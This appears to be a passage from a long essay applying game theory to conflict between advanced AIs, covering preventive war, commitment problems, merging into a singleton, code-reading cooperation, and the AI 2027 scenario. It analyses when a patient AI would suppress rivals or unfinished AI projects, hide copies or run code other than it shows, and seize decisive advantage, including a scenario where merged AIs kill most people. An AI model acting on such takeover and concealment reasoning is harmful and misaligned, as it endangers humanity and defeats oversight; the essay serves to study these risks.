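The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two AIs each decide every year whether to raid the other. If neither does, each gets 3 points. If only one raids, it gets 5 and its victim gets 0. If both raid, each gets 1. If each considers only the current year, raiding is better whatever the other does, so both raid and each get 1 instead of 3.

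Now suppose they play every year, and each leaves the other alone until it is raided, then raids every year after that. With a discount factor of δ, keeping the peace is worth 3/(1 − δ). Breaking it brings 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Peace is worth at least as much as raiding if δ is 0.5 or more. When δ is 0.9, peace is worth 30, compared with 14 for raiding.

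Patience also makes up for slow detection. If the victim took ten years to notice its losses, the threshold would rise to about 0.93, which an agent with a 5% discount rate would still meet.

The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. Raiding forever is also an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing strategy alone, however patient the players are. McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, add that the strategies that sustain cooperation tend to be fragile. After a raid, both AIs would do better to resume cooperation than to punish each other forever. If they both know this in advance, the threat of punishment deters raids much less.

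The example also assumes that no raid can permanently eliminate anyone. Suppose instead that a surprise raid has a chance q of destroying the victim, and that the raider then collects 6 a year, everything the two used to share. If the victim survives, it stays on guard and the two raid each other as before. The discount factor needed for peace becomes 2/(4 − 5q). With a 20% chance of destroying the victim, it rises from 0.5 to 0.67. At 40% it reaches 1, and above that even a perfectly patient AI does better by raiding, because a destroyed victim can't retaliate.

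### When victory lasts

*Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) models opponents who can either divide a pie peacefully or fight over it. Fighting is wasteful, so within a single period they do better to settle. But in this model an advantage won today carries over and compounds, so a side that settles for a share of today's pie gives up its chance of a permanent advantage. Garfinkel and Skaperdas found that war can be an equilibrium even though neither side misjudges the other, and that it becomes more likely the more the future matters.

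Their model has a last period, but McBride and Skaperdas built a version that can go on forever. In each period, both sides first buy arms, because nobody could enforce an agreement to disarm. One side then offers the other a share of the pie. If the other accepts, they divide it and face the same choice next period. If it refuses, they fight, and the war destroys part of that period's pie. The winner keeps the rest, takes the whole pie in every later period and never has to buy arms again.

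A more generous offer can't always prevent this war. Peace saves whatever the war would have destroyed, but it commits both sides to paying for arms forever. They fight if the second amount is larger:

δ(a₁ + a₂)/(1 − δ) > D.

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two sides' spending on arms in each period, and D is the amount that a war destroys. When this condition holds, war leaves the two sides with more in total than peace does, so no division of the peacetime total can make both prefer peace.

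As an illustration, let two equals share a pie of 1 each year and each spend 0.05 on arms. A war costs each of them that year's arms and destroys 80% of that year's pie. Each side has an even chance of winning. In peace, each gets 0.45 a year, for a total of 0.45/(1 − δ). In war, each can expect

0.5 × (0.2 + δ/(1 − δ)) − 0.05.

| Yearly discount rate | Discount factor | Total from peace | Expected total from war |
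|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.80 | 2.25 | 2.05 |
| 12.5% | 0.89 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 9.45 | 10.05 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 45.45 | 50.05 |

Both sides prefer war once the discount factor exceeds about 0.89, which means a discount rate below 12.5%, so an agent doesn't have to be unusually patient to fight. The war destroys 0.8 once and saves 0.1 a year afterwards, so an agent that doesn't discount recovers the loss in eight years.

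Patience also makes peace more expensive if the two sides can choose how much to spend on arms. More of the future is at stake in a war, so each side buys more arms to improve its chances. When McBride and Skaperdas let each side choose its spending and set its chance of winning equal to its share of all arms, the threshold for the same war drops from 0.89 to about 0.54. The formula soon becomes unrealistic, though, because at a discount factor of 0.9 each side would want to spend more than twice the whole pie on arms every year. McBride and Skaperdas acknowledge that spending limits might prevent some of these wars.

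### What makes peace better again

In the illustration, war never raises the two sides' expected total by more than about 11%, however patient they are, because it saves them only the money for arms. Modest changes to the illustration can reverse war's advantage.

Suppose the war permanently destroys part of the pie. A fully patient side compares 0.45 a year in peace with half of whatever remains after the war, so it prefers peace if the war destroys more than 10%. If the war destroys 5%, a side would fight only if its discount rate were below about 6%.

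The same 10% limit applies to what the winner spends on security after the war. If watching for new challengers took more than 10% of the pie each year, the two sides would have done better to go on arming against each other. The model assumes that no new challenger ever appears, which may be its least realistic assumption for an AI whose rivals can be rebuilt from published ideas.

The illustration also assumes that both sides are risk-neutral, so each is indifferent between certainly getting half of the resources and having an even chance of getting all or none. An agent that valued resources by their square root would value each year of peace at 0.67 and each year after a war at 0.5 on average. It would keep the peace however patient it was, unless it had to spend more than half of its share on arms.

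A longer war deters impatient agents much more than patient ones. If the same war lasted ten years, with 80% of the pie lost each year, the threshold would rise from 0.89 to about 0.988. An agent with a 5% discount rate would then keep the peace, while one with a 1% rate would still fight. McBride and Skaperdas studied wars in which a side has to win several battles and found that peace becomes more likely but never certain.

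The damage from war may also depend on how heavily the two sides are armed. *The Costs of Conflict* (Smith and colleagues, 2014) compares a model in which war's destructiveness is fixed with one in which it depends on the level of arms, and finds that cooperation is more likely in the second. So an arms race can make peace more expensive and also make war more frightening, and we can't tell from the model which effect is stronger in general.

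If someone can enforce disarmament, peace is better than war for each side at any discount rate. Each side gets 0.5 a year and spends nothing on arms. A war would reduce its payoff by 0.45 on average, with no gain to offset the loss.

But that margin of 0.45 stays the same while the stakes grow with patience, so a patient agent needs an extremely reliable agreement. Suppose there is some chance each year that the other side secretly rearms and takes everything. An agent with a discount rate of 12.5% would still prefer disarmament to war if that chance were below about 1.4%. For an agent with a rate of 1%, it would have to be below about 0.009%. With a rate of zero and an endless future, any constant chance of betrayal would be too high. Whether AIs could enforce agreements on one another that reliably is a separate question.

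### The commitment problem

Nearly every war has some alternative deal that both sides should have preferred. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses the example of a strong country with an 80% chance of beating a weak one. If they split what was at stake roughly 80/20, each would get about what it could expect from fighting, without the losses of war.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders don't find such deals. One reason is that each side knows more about its own strength and resolve than the other does, and has an incentive to exaggerate both. Another is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting can fail because one of them couldn't be held to it later. Two countries might agree on a border today, but if one will be much stronger in ten years, nobody can stop the stronger one from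 asking for more.

Fearon also considered prizes that the two sides can't divide. Two AIs that both want to be the singleton seem to face this problem, since there can be only one. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that even an indivisible prize leaves room for a better deal than war. If a war would give one side the prize with a 60% chance, both would do better to hold a lottery with the same odds and skip the fighting. But the loser would still have its army and could fight anyway. So the indivisibility of supreme power would explain a war between AIs only if they also had no way to make the loser accept the result.

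Better information wouldn't always prevent conflict. According to Powell, the usual models that explain war by a lack of information imply that a fully informed side would always rather make concessions than fight. He thinks this fits the Second World War badly. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s, but as it learned more about what would satisfy him, it became less willing to make those concessions. Two AIs that could read each other's goals perfectly might likewise find that they had good reason to fight.

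Powell treats the burden of arms as a separate cause of war. A state may fight because protecting itself from a threat forever would take more resources than trying to eliminate it. The illustration with two equals, where neither is rising or declining, uses this reasoning. The commitment problem, by contrast, is worst when one side is catching up.

### A leader whose rival is catching up

A state starts a preventive war because it expects the balance of power to turn against it. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, distinguish this from a preemptive war, which a state starts because it fears an immediate attack. The fear behind a preventive war is about the long run, so it matters most to a patient agent.

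The rising side would like to promise that it won't exploit its future strength, and the declining side would like to believe it. But both know the promise will be worthless once the rising side is dominant, according to *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* from Political Violence at a Glance.

Powell works out when this leads to war. Let d be the fraction of all present and future benefits that a war would destroy, and let Δ be the increase in the rising side's chance of winning. If the discount factor is high enough, the declining side attacks when

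Δ(1 − d) > d.

The reason is that the rising side is limited in what it can offer. It can hand over everything in dispute today, but it can't credibly promise that it will later accept less than it could then get by fighting.

Suppose a leading AI has a 90% chance of winning a war today, but next year its rival will have a 60% chance. A war would permanently destroy 20% of the pie the two divide each year. If the leader fights now, it can expect 72% of the original pie each year. If it doesn't fight, the best deal it can hope for is the whole pie this year and 52% in every later year, because the rival could by then get 48% by force. The leader attacks if it is patient enough, with a discount factor above about 0.58. If a war would destroy more than a third of the pie, the leader accepts the deal however patient it is.

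Powell emphasizes shifts in power that are both large and rapid, but how rapid a shift must be to provoke an attack depends on the leader's patience. If a rival took ten years to catch up and let the leader have everything in dispute until then, the leader would still attack if its discount rate were below about 5.5%. If catching up took a century, the leader would attack only if its rate were below about 0.5%. For a patient maximizer with an endless future, any number of good years at the start is negligible, so a slow decline is nearly as bad as a sudden one. Such an agent differs greatly in this respect from any human government.

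An unfinished AI project is an extreme case of a rising rival, because it could go from having no chance of winning to having an even chance, and stopping it early might do little damage. The conditions for a preventive attack are therefore easiest to meet before the rival can bargain for itself. Its developers could bargain in its place, for instance by offering not to finish it, but the leader would then have to trust or monitor them. The United States faced a version of this choice when it alone had nuclear weapons.

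Buying off a rival may make things worse. Baliga and Sjöström describe "Ethelred's trap", named after an English king who paid Danish invaders to go away. If wealth brings power, each payment makes the next demand harder to resist. An AI that gave a rival computing power in exchange for peace could fall into the same trap. But if the rival's power rises smoothly with its wealth, and the rival can at least keep short-term promises, Baliga and Sjöström report that a series of short deals may avoid war. Each small transfer of computing power can't change the balance much, and the AI can stop after any of them. This would work less well if a little more computing power could suddenly make the rival far more capable.

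*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that Fearon's two reasons, applied to countries, add to a significant risk of war before one state develops artificial superintelligence. The commitment problem is the more important one in its argument. A country that expected AI to make a rival permanently dominant could not rely on any promise the rival made beforehand.

The theory does less well at predicting who starts wars. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that in the models of Fearon and Powell a rising state has every reason to wait in peace until it is stronger. Yet they count Germany and Japan in the Second World War among the weak and rising states that went to war. So a leading AI couldn't assume that its weaker rivals would not attack it while they grew.

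### A laboratory test

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested how a longer future affected the choices of 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in three sessions of 24. The students played in pairs and changed partners after every match. The instructions used the neutral words "split" and "flip" for the two choices and did not mention war.

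In each match, two students competed for 100 points a round, and each paid a fee of 30, which stood for arms. If both chose to split, each received 20 points after the fee in every round played. If either chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner got 40 points in that round and the loser lost 30. In any later rounds, the winner received 100 points a round with no fee, and the loser received nothing.

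The chance that a match would continue after each round set the length of the future. This chance was 0%, 50% or 75%, for an average of one, two or four rounds. Each student made one choice per match. According to the theory, a student who wanted the most points on average should flip if the chance of continuing was above one in three.

| Chance of another round | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from a flip | Students choosing to flip | Matches in which both split |
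|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The students fought far more when there was a future to fight over, and the rise from 27% to 63% or 66% was much too large to be chance. The small difference between the 50% and 75% conditions could easily have been chance, even though the gain from flipping was much bigger at 75%. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that some students were risk-averse, or that the order of the three conditions affected them.

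About 54% of the students flipped more often in both longer conditions than in the one-round condition, as predicted. Some did the opposite, and a few always or never flipped. Of the students who could explain afterwards why a longer match made flipping more attractive, 67% behaved as predicted, compared with 20% of the rest.

Dal Bó used the same three probabilities in a 2005 prisoner's dilemma experiment, and McBride and Skaperdas report that cooperation in it rose as future interaction became more likely. So a higher chance of future interaction made people more peaceful in a game where victims could retaliate and more aggressive in one where they couldn't. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley also found that a greater chance of continued interaction makes war more likely, in that experiment because one side's bargaining strength was going to change.

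The 2014 experiment is good evidence that people respond to the incentive once someone has set it up for them, but not that real conflicts have this structure. The students couldn't negotiate over shares, choose how much to spend on arms, or break a peace they had made. They also started with enough points that no loss could bankrupt them, so nobody faced anything like permanent defeat outside the game. The longest condition lasted four rounds on average, while the argument about patient maximizers concerns futures of billions of years.

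The table also shows that almost half of the pairs in one-round matches ended up in conflict, even though flipping lowered everyone's expected points. This happened because one student was enough to start a conflict. Peace among several AIs could fail in the same way if even one of them misjudged its interests.

### When patience turns into suppression

The example with two equals assumes that neither side in the armed peace ever loses by surprise, which leaves out the danger that matters most in the argument about singletons. If the agent instead runs a constant risk of defeat while it lives beside a rival, patience makes peace much less attractive.

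Suppose again that each side gets 0.45 a year in peace and that the winner of a war gets 1 a year afterwards. The agent also faces a 0.01% yearly risk from accidents, which a victory wouldn't remove. The table shows the lowest chance of winning at which the agent would prefer war, ignoring the damage done during the war.

| Yearly chance of losing everything to the rival in peacetime | Patient maximizer | Agent that discounts at 5% |
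|---|---|---|
| none | 45% | 45% |
| 0.01% | 22.5% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 4.1% | 44% |
| 1% | 0.45% | 38% |

If peace is perfectly safe, the patient maximizer and the agent that discounts at 5% need the same odds of winning before they would start a war. If peace carries a 1% yearly danger, the patient maximizer would start a war that it expected to lose more than 99 times out of 100, because it prefers a tiny chance of a very long future to the near certainty of about a century. The agent that discounts at 5% would still want a better than one-in-three chance of winning.

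This is the clearest case of patience leading an agent to suppress its rivals, but it holds only if the danger during peace persists whatever the agent does and victory ends that danger for good. If better defences or inspection could cut the peacetime danger to 0.01%, the agent would want at least a 22.5% chance of winning before it attacked.

The agent should also delay an attack if waiting would improve its odds by more than the danger in the meantime would reduce them. A patient agent that expects to grow stronger can therefore look peaceful for a long time, but the same agent would attack early if it expected its rival to catch up.

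## Could rivals form a singleton by agreement?

An agent that fears a rival could merge with it into one decision-maker instead of attacking it or living beside it. The rival would then no longer be an outside threat. The definition of a singleton doesn't require it to have defeated anyone. Bostrom even allows for one that forms because all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept the same basic values.

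A patient agent could accept very poor terms for that security. Suppose it holds 60% of all resources, its rival has a 1% chance each year of taking everything, and accidents add 0.01% to the yearly risk. By the earlier formula, it can expect 0.6/0.0101, or about 59 years' worth of the world's output. If a merger removes the threat from the rival, a share s of the joint output is worth s/0.0001. A patient maximizer gains from any share above about 0.6%, while an agent that discounts at 5% a year would want at least 50%. The patient maximizer would ask for much more than 0.6% if it had a good chance of winning a war, so the terms depend on what each side could get by fighting.

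### What there is to bargain over

Suppose two risk-neutral agents have 60% and 40% chances of winning a war that would destroy 5% of everything. By fighting, the first can expect 60% of the remaining 95%, or 57% of the original total, and the second can expect 38%. Any split that gives the first between 57% and 62% is therefore better for both. This five-point range equals the share the war would destroy, and dividing it equally gives the first agent 59.5% and the second 40.5%.

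The range is much wider if the agents dislike risk. If each agent's utility were the square root of its resources, both would prefer any split that gave the first between about 34% and 85% to war. An agent desperate to avoid losing everything may therefore settle for far less than would be expected from its strength.

Overconfidence can eliminate the range of deals both agents would accept. If the first agent thinks it has a 64% chance of winning and the second thinks it has a 42% chance, they want at least 60.8% and 39.9%, which add up to 100.7%. In this example, no deal is possible once their estimates of their own chances add up to more than about 105%.

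The agents also have to consider betrayal. With a 59.5% share, the first agent would still prefer the deal to war if its total risk of losing everything through betrayal were below about 4%. The limit for the second is about 6%. A patient agent can accept a risk of that size once, but not every year forever. A treaty between separate agents carries a recurring risk because each side survives and could break its promise later (the commitment problem). A merger might confine most of the risk to the period when it takes place.

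### Building a joint successor

In *trade or merge?* (2008), a post to a mailing list about advanced AI, Wei Dai compares cooperating AIs to two companies that can either trade or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and accept that each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that managers and employees serve the company's interests instead of their own.

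Dai thinks two AIs could merge without that drawback. They would build a third AI to maximize a weighted average of their goals, then give it all their information and assets. They would have to verify its goal only once, while building it. He suggests that if this works, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

It is hard to choose weights that make the successor follow the agreed split. Suppose one AI wants paperclips, the other wants staples, and a paperclip takes as much matter as a staple. If the AIs agree to a 59.5/40.5 split in favor of paperclips and use those numbers as the weights, their successor will make only paperclips, because each piece of matter adds more to the weighted total as a paperclip than as a staple. If the weights are equal, every split gives the same total, so the successor has no reason to choose the agreed one.

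*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) discusses this problem in a more general model, where two players build a machine to act for them. Critch looks for Pareto optimal policies, meaning those that can't be improved for one player without making the other worse off. Each of these policies is best for some weighting of the two players' goals, but many policies may be best for the same weighting. Critch suggests adjusting the goals very slightly so that only one policy is best. In the example, each extra paperclip or staple could count for slightly less than the one before.

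The AIs could also hold a lottery, like the one Powell describes for an indivisible prize. They could agree to build a paperclip maximizer with a probability of 59.5% and a staple maximizer otherwise. Two risk-neutral agents would value this lottery as much as the split. Critch's machine can do something similar by drawing a random number at the start and then following the policy it selects. If both sides hand over their resources before the draw, the loser can't reject the result by going to war, whereas in Powell's example it could.

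For some goals a lottery is necessary. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), Dai imagines one AI that succeeds only if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and another that succeeds only if at least 60% becomes staples. They can't both succeed, and an even split would make both fail. If they merged into a successor that maximized a weighted sum of their utilities, it would pursue whichever goal was even slightly more likely to succeed. The other AI could foresee this and would refuse to merge. A fair lottery would give each AI close to a 50% chance of success.

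### When the two sides disagree about the facts

Two AIs may also have different beliefs, and Dai shows that a merged AI that averages them can turn down gambles that each AI would take alone. Suppose two AIs find a locked safe. Trying a combination costs $1, which would be worth 2 points to either AI if spent elsewhere, and the contents are worth 3 points. Each AI is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they disagree on what it is. Separately, each would try its own and expect 2.7 points. A merged AI with averaged beliefs would give each combination only a 45% chance, so it would expect 1.35 points from trying either one. That is less than the 2 points it could get by spending the dollar elsewhere, so it wouldn't try either.

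Critch proves that a Pareto optimal machine must use each player's own beliefs when judging how well a plan serves that player. After each observation, it must also multiply the weight it gives each player by the probability that player had assigned to the observation, so players who predict better gain influence.

His example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance that it will look green. Bob thinks the reverse. If the robot always shares the cake equally, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 27, so both prefer this policy.

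If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. The robot then scores giving Alice everything at 27 and sharing at 20. Critch compares the arrangement to a bet that both players are happy to make because each expects to win.

But a patient agent could lose control this way even if no one breaks the agreement. Suppose two AIs start with weights of 60% and 40%, and the first assigns each of ten observations half the probability that the second does. The first AI's weight falls to about 0.15%.

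The result assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If one AI learns that the other has seen evidence it hasn't, it should change its beliefs, and Critch suggests it might even give up some weight in exchange for the information. AIs that shared all their evidence before merging might therefore have few bets left to make.

### Could AIs make more believable promises?

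Programs may be able to read each other's code before they make a deal, whereas people can't inspect one another's minds. In what game theorists call a "program equilibrium", each player submits a program that can read the other's code, and neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Access to the other's code can make cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, where no one can punish a betrayal later.

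The simplest such program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot and point out that it would defect against a program that behaves identically but is written differently. They developed two more flexible programs. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. PrudentBot also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

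| Program | Against a differently written version of itself | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

Two FairBots cooperate instead of waiting forever for each other to go first, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "both FairBots cooperate". If it had a proof, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot then finds the proof and cooperates. As long as the underlying logic is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot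 by defecting while it cooperates.

A promise to cooperate whatever happens doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because the other side does best by exploiting it. Kalai and colleagues (2010) proposed conditional commitments, which let each player make its action depend on the other players' commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that this may be impractical, because agents have to reveal their commitment strategies or, in DiGiovanni and Clifton's 2023 work, their models' source code.

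These results show that readable code can make cooperation rational, but the programs they study are far simpler than any advanced AI. Nobody can currently read a large neural network's code and prove how it will behave in a negotiation. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, argues that a commitment method should work for a wide range of promises and depend little on how a particular AI is built. A method that required both sides to be short logical programs would depend too much on how they are built.

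Cryptography may help in the meantime. Sun, Crapis and colleagues write in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that cryptographic commitment systems already coordinate algorithms whose opponents have strong financial reasons to cheat. They caution that other commitment methods may fail to protect privacy or let a mediator manipulate the result. Even a reliable system would have to withstand far stronger incentives to cheat if control of the world were at stake.

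### What could make a merger fail

An AI could hide a copy of itself before handing over its resources. If two AIs agreed to shut down simultaneously, each would have an incentive to leave something running. If either did, their successor would start with a rival that knew exactly how it worked. Bostrom expects better surveillance and lie detection to make a singleton easier to form, and cryptography to make some kinds harder. Cryptography could help AIs both keep their promises and hide copies.

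An AI could also show its rival one program and run another. Dai thinks verifying a new AI during construction would be much easier than finding out what code an existing AI is running. But if one side is a much better engineer, it might hide a flaw in the new AI that the other can't find. Even if both sides built the new AI honestly, its goals could drift later, as a distant colony's might.

Unequal growth during the talks could give one side a reason to start a preventive war. Suppose the first agent's chance of winning a war will rise from 60% to 70% over the next year. By then it will want at least 66.5%, which leaves at most 33.5% for the second agent. The second could expect 38% from fighting now, so it has reason to attack unless the first agrees to an irreversible deal soon. The first has reason to delay because its position is improving. To avoid war, they would have to complete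 the merger quickly or stop growing while they negotiate.

As in Fearon's account of war, each side has reason to exaggerate its strength. Critch lists this among the problems his model doesn't solve: Alice might overstate what she could get without a deal so that Bob will give her more weight. Letting Bob inspect her code could show whether she is exaggerating, but it might also show him how to defeat her if the talks fail.

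Finally, an agreement can't bind rivals that don't exist yet. Even if two AIs merged perfectly, people could build a new rival a year later. The merged AI could promise a share to every newcomer that agreed to join, but this would reward people for building new rivals. It could instead sign agreements with developers, though it would then have to watch everyone who might become one.

### The deal in *AI 2027*

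*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of rapid AI progress, includes a merger of this kind in one of its two endings. The leading American AI, Agent-5, and its Chinese counterpart have different goals, and neither shares its developers' goals. They first agree to support each other against humans. After a huge arms build-up, they propose that a new AI, Consensus-1, replace them both.

Consensus-1 serves a compromise between the two AIs, which didn't want to fight each other, though the governments believe it will want both countries to flourish. It has no rival, and it waits until it is very likely to succeed before killing almost everyone in 2030. Agent-5 has been similarly careful, because a few years' delay loses it almost nothing, while acting too soon might let humans stop it.

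In *AI 2027*, the two AIs carry out the deal by jointly designing Consensus-1 and its hardware, then replacing their old systems in stages while monitoring each other. If one side breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight both its opponent and the 30% of its own infrastructure that now obeys the treaty. Either side could hide a data centre, but once most of its infrastructure runs Consensus-1, that infrastructure will search for the hidden data centre. *AI 2027* acknowledges that nobody can build such a successor today, because that would require a reliable way to give a superintelligence a chosen goal.

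In AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), hardware is the main difficulty. Three AIs need almost a year to make enough chips that can run only their joint successor. To keep anyone from getting ahead in the meantime, countries shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between many of the remaining chips. They also have to hope that hidden computers make up less than 5% of the total.

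In that scenario, bargaining power depends on more than the ability to win. Two AIs with hostile goals obtain 75% of space, even though they think they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world. Humanity and the AI that represents it accept the remaining 25% because they are more afraid than the hostile AIs of losing everything, and because only they care about the deaths a war would cause.

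Both scenarios show how a merger might work, but they aren't evidence that one would happen. The follow-up took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. Its author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it served the interests of many nations, but both endings ran into problems. The author doesn't know whether the two scenarios are similar because of "a lack of imagination" or because of a real feature of the world.

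### What happens to everyone else

An agreement among AIs doesn't have to benefit anyone who isn't part of it. In the bargaining example, each side's share depends on what it could get by fighting, so people who had no chance of winning and couldn't damage anything would have no claim to a share. Pareto optimality wouldn't protect them either, because, as Critch points out, a policy that maximizes one player's goals and ignores the other's is also Pareto optimal.

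PrudentBot likewise cooperates with programs that would punish a defector and exploits those that cooperate whatever happens. Barasz and colleagues consider this an improvement on FairBot, but it would be bad for people who could not withdraw their cooperation.

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that people could live comfortably among much more capable robots if the robots used the same laws to keep the peace with one another and with us. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* objects that AIs that can merge their goals would not need laws among themselves. People would then lose the protection of a legal system that the AIs had their own reasons to maintain.

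The essay also warns that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it might be unable to merge with one that doesn't. If merging gives AIs a large advantage, the ones that people can still control could be left out.

People could still receive something if they had the power to do damage, or if one of the merging AIs cared about them. One billionth of the reachable galaxies would be about 20 galaxies. But giving people's interests a tiny weight in the successor's goal might not secure even that, because a successor that maximizes a weighted sum can give everything to the goal with the larger weight, as with the paperclips and staples. People would be safer with a guaranteed share, or with a goal whose first few units count for far more than the rest.

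People would also do better to negotiate early. Bostrom notes that a singleton created before anyone gains a decisive advantage could distribute its benefits more equally than one created by the winner. Critch had a similar hope, and his main example is two nations deciding whether to build a powerful AI together instead of racing. At that stage, people would be parties to the agreement, and the weighted sum would include their own goals.

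### How much of the case for suppression survives?

The possibility of agreement weakens the case for war most when the rivals are nearly equal. In the example with 60% and 40% chances, fighting destroys 5% of everything, and each side would accept a betrayal risk of roughly 4% to 6% to avoid that loss. If two AIs could verify their successor that reliably, even patient maximizers would do better to merge than to fight.

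The possibility of agreement hardly affects the case for stopping a weak rival. Suppose the leader has a 99.9% chance of winning and the conflict would destroy only 0.01% of everything. An agreement could then gain the leader at most 0.01% of the total, so a risk of betrayal of just over 1 in 10,000 would make fighting the better choice. An unfinished AI project is usually this weak. The leader has little reason to offer the project's developers anything unless they have other ways to resist or the leader cares about them.

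Merging could spare two powerful AIs a war with each other, but their successor would have the same reasons as any other singleton to prevent new rivals. Consensus-1 would have to find hidden data centres, and a patient successor would have to keep looking for as long as anyone could build another AI.

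## Would a leading AI get the chance to shut out its rivals, and would it take it?

An AI that wants to stop its rivals while they are weak first needs what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for world domination. It might never get one, because rivals may catch up too quickly or its developers may keep control of it. If it did get one, it might choose not to use it, as the United States arguably did when it alone had nuclear weapons.

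### How a small lead could become decisive

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a leading AI's chance to shut out its rivals depends mainly on the speed of the "takeoff", the rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before another begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects could go through it together, and perhaps none would ever get overwhelmingly ahead. If its length is somewhere in between, either outcome is possible.

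To see how far apart competing projects tend to be, Bostrom compared the United States and the Soviet Union in six technologies that both considered strategically important.

| Technology | First country | Months until the other had it |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 |
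| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States | 60 |

He notes that these gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Followers often had help from spies and published information, and news that an invention works can itself encourage others to build it.

A follower can begin its own takeoff before the leader has finished and still lose. In Bostrom's example, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover point, after which its own work drives most of its improvement, and three more months to become strongly superintelligent. The second project starts six months after the first, so when the leader becomes strongly superintelligent, the follower is still three months short of the crossover point. Bostrom thinks the leader could use that gap to disable the competing projects and make its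 control permanent.

The same lead in months can mean very different leads in ability. Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart. If ability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times.

The example assumes that the leader pulls away late. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading group's discussion of the chapter, Katja Grace (2014) points out that most of an AI's improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world. This suggests that the rest of the world improves at a similar pace during that period.

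Followers can also copy the leader. But Bostrom thinks a follower too far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries, because the leader has moved on to technology the follower lacks. A leader could also prevent leaks. An AI might do this better than a human organization, since its parts needn't have private interests and it has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe. Ideas that need no new equipment are the easiest to hide. British government cryptographers knew two of the most important ideas in public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, before academics discovered them in 1976 and 1978.

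Bostrom expects that a project might need many months to switch to a better approach, even if it could watch the leader closely. One participant in the reading group asked why a rival with access to the leader's code couldn't simply run it. Others replied that the code might suit only the leader's hardware, or that the rival might take a while to admit its own approach was worse. Such delays would give the leader some extra time, but theft could still erase most of a lead that took years to build.

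### Why Christiano doubts it

In a guest section of *Superintelligence 7*, Christiano argued that new technologies don't usually give small groups a decisive advantage. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless its technology is good enough to make up for its size. It also has a reason to sell or lease its invention, because a technology is more useful the more widely people use it. Countries at war have a reason not to share with the enemy, but even then Christiano expected coalitions to share among themselves until only a handful of factions remained.

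Anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain why. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

To gain his 10,000-fold advantage within Bostrom's six-month lead, the leader would have to double its productivity about 13 times, or about once every two weeks. The required increase depends on the size of the team, though. By the same reckoning, a developer with a hundred billion dollars to spend would need only a hundredfold increase, or one doubling about every four weeks.

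Another participant thought Christiano had overestimated what an AI would need. They argued that it might have to overcome only the world's armies, which are a small part of the economy, or that it could steal wealth faster than the economy produces it. Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought AI looked better suited to producing things than to war, and that others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it take theirs.

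He conceded that if AI research suddenly became the most important resource in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if most of the world didn't expect them. So the two disagree mostly about how likely a sudden jump is.

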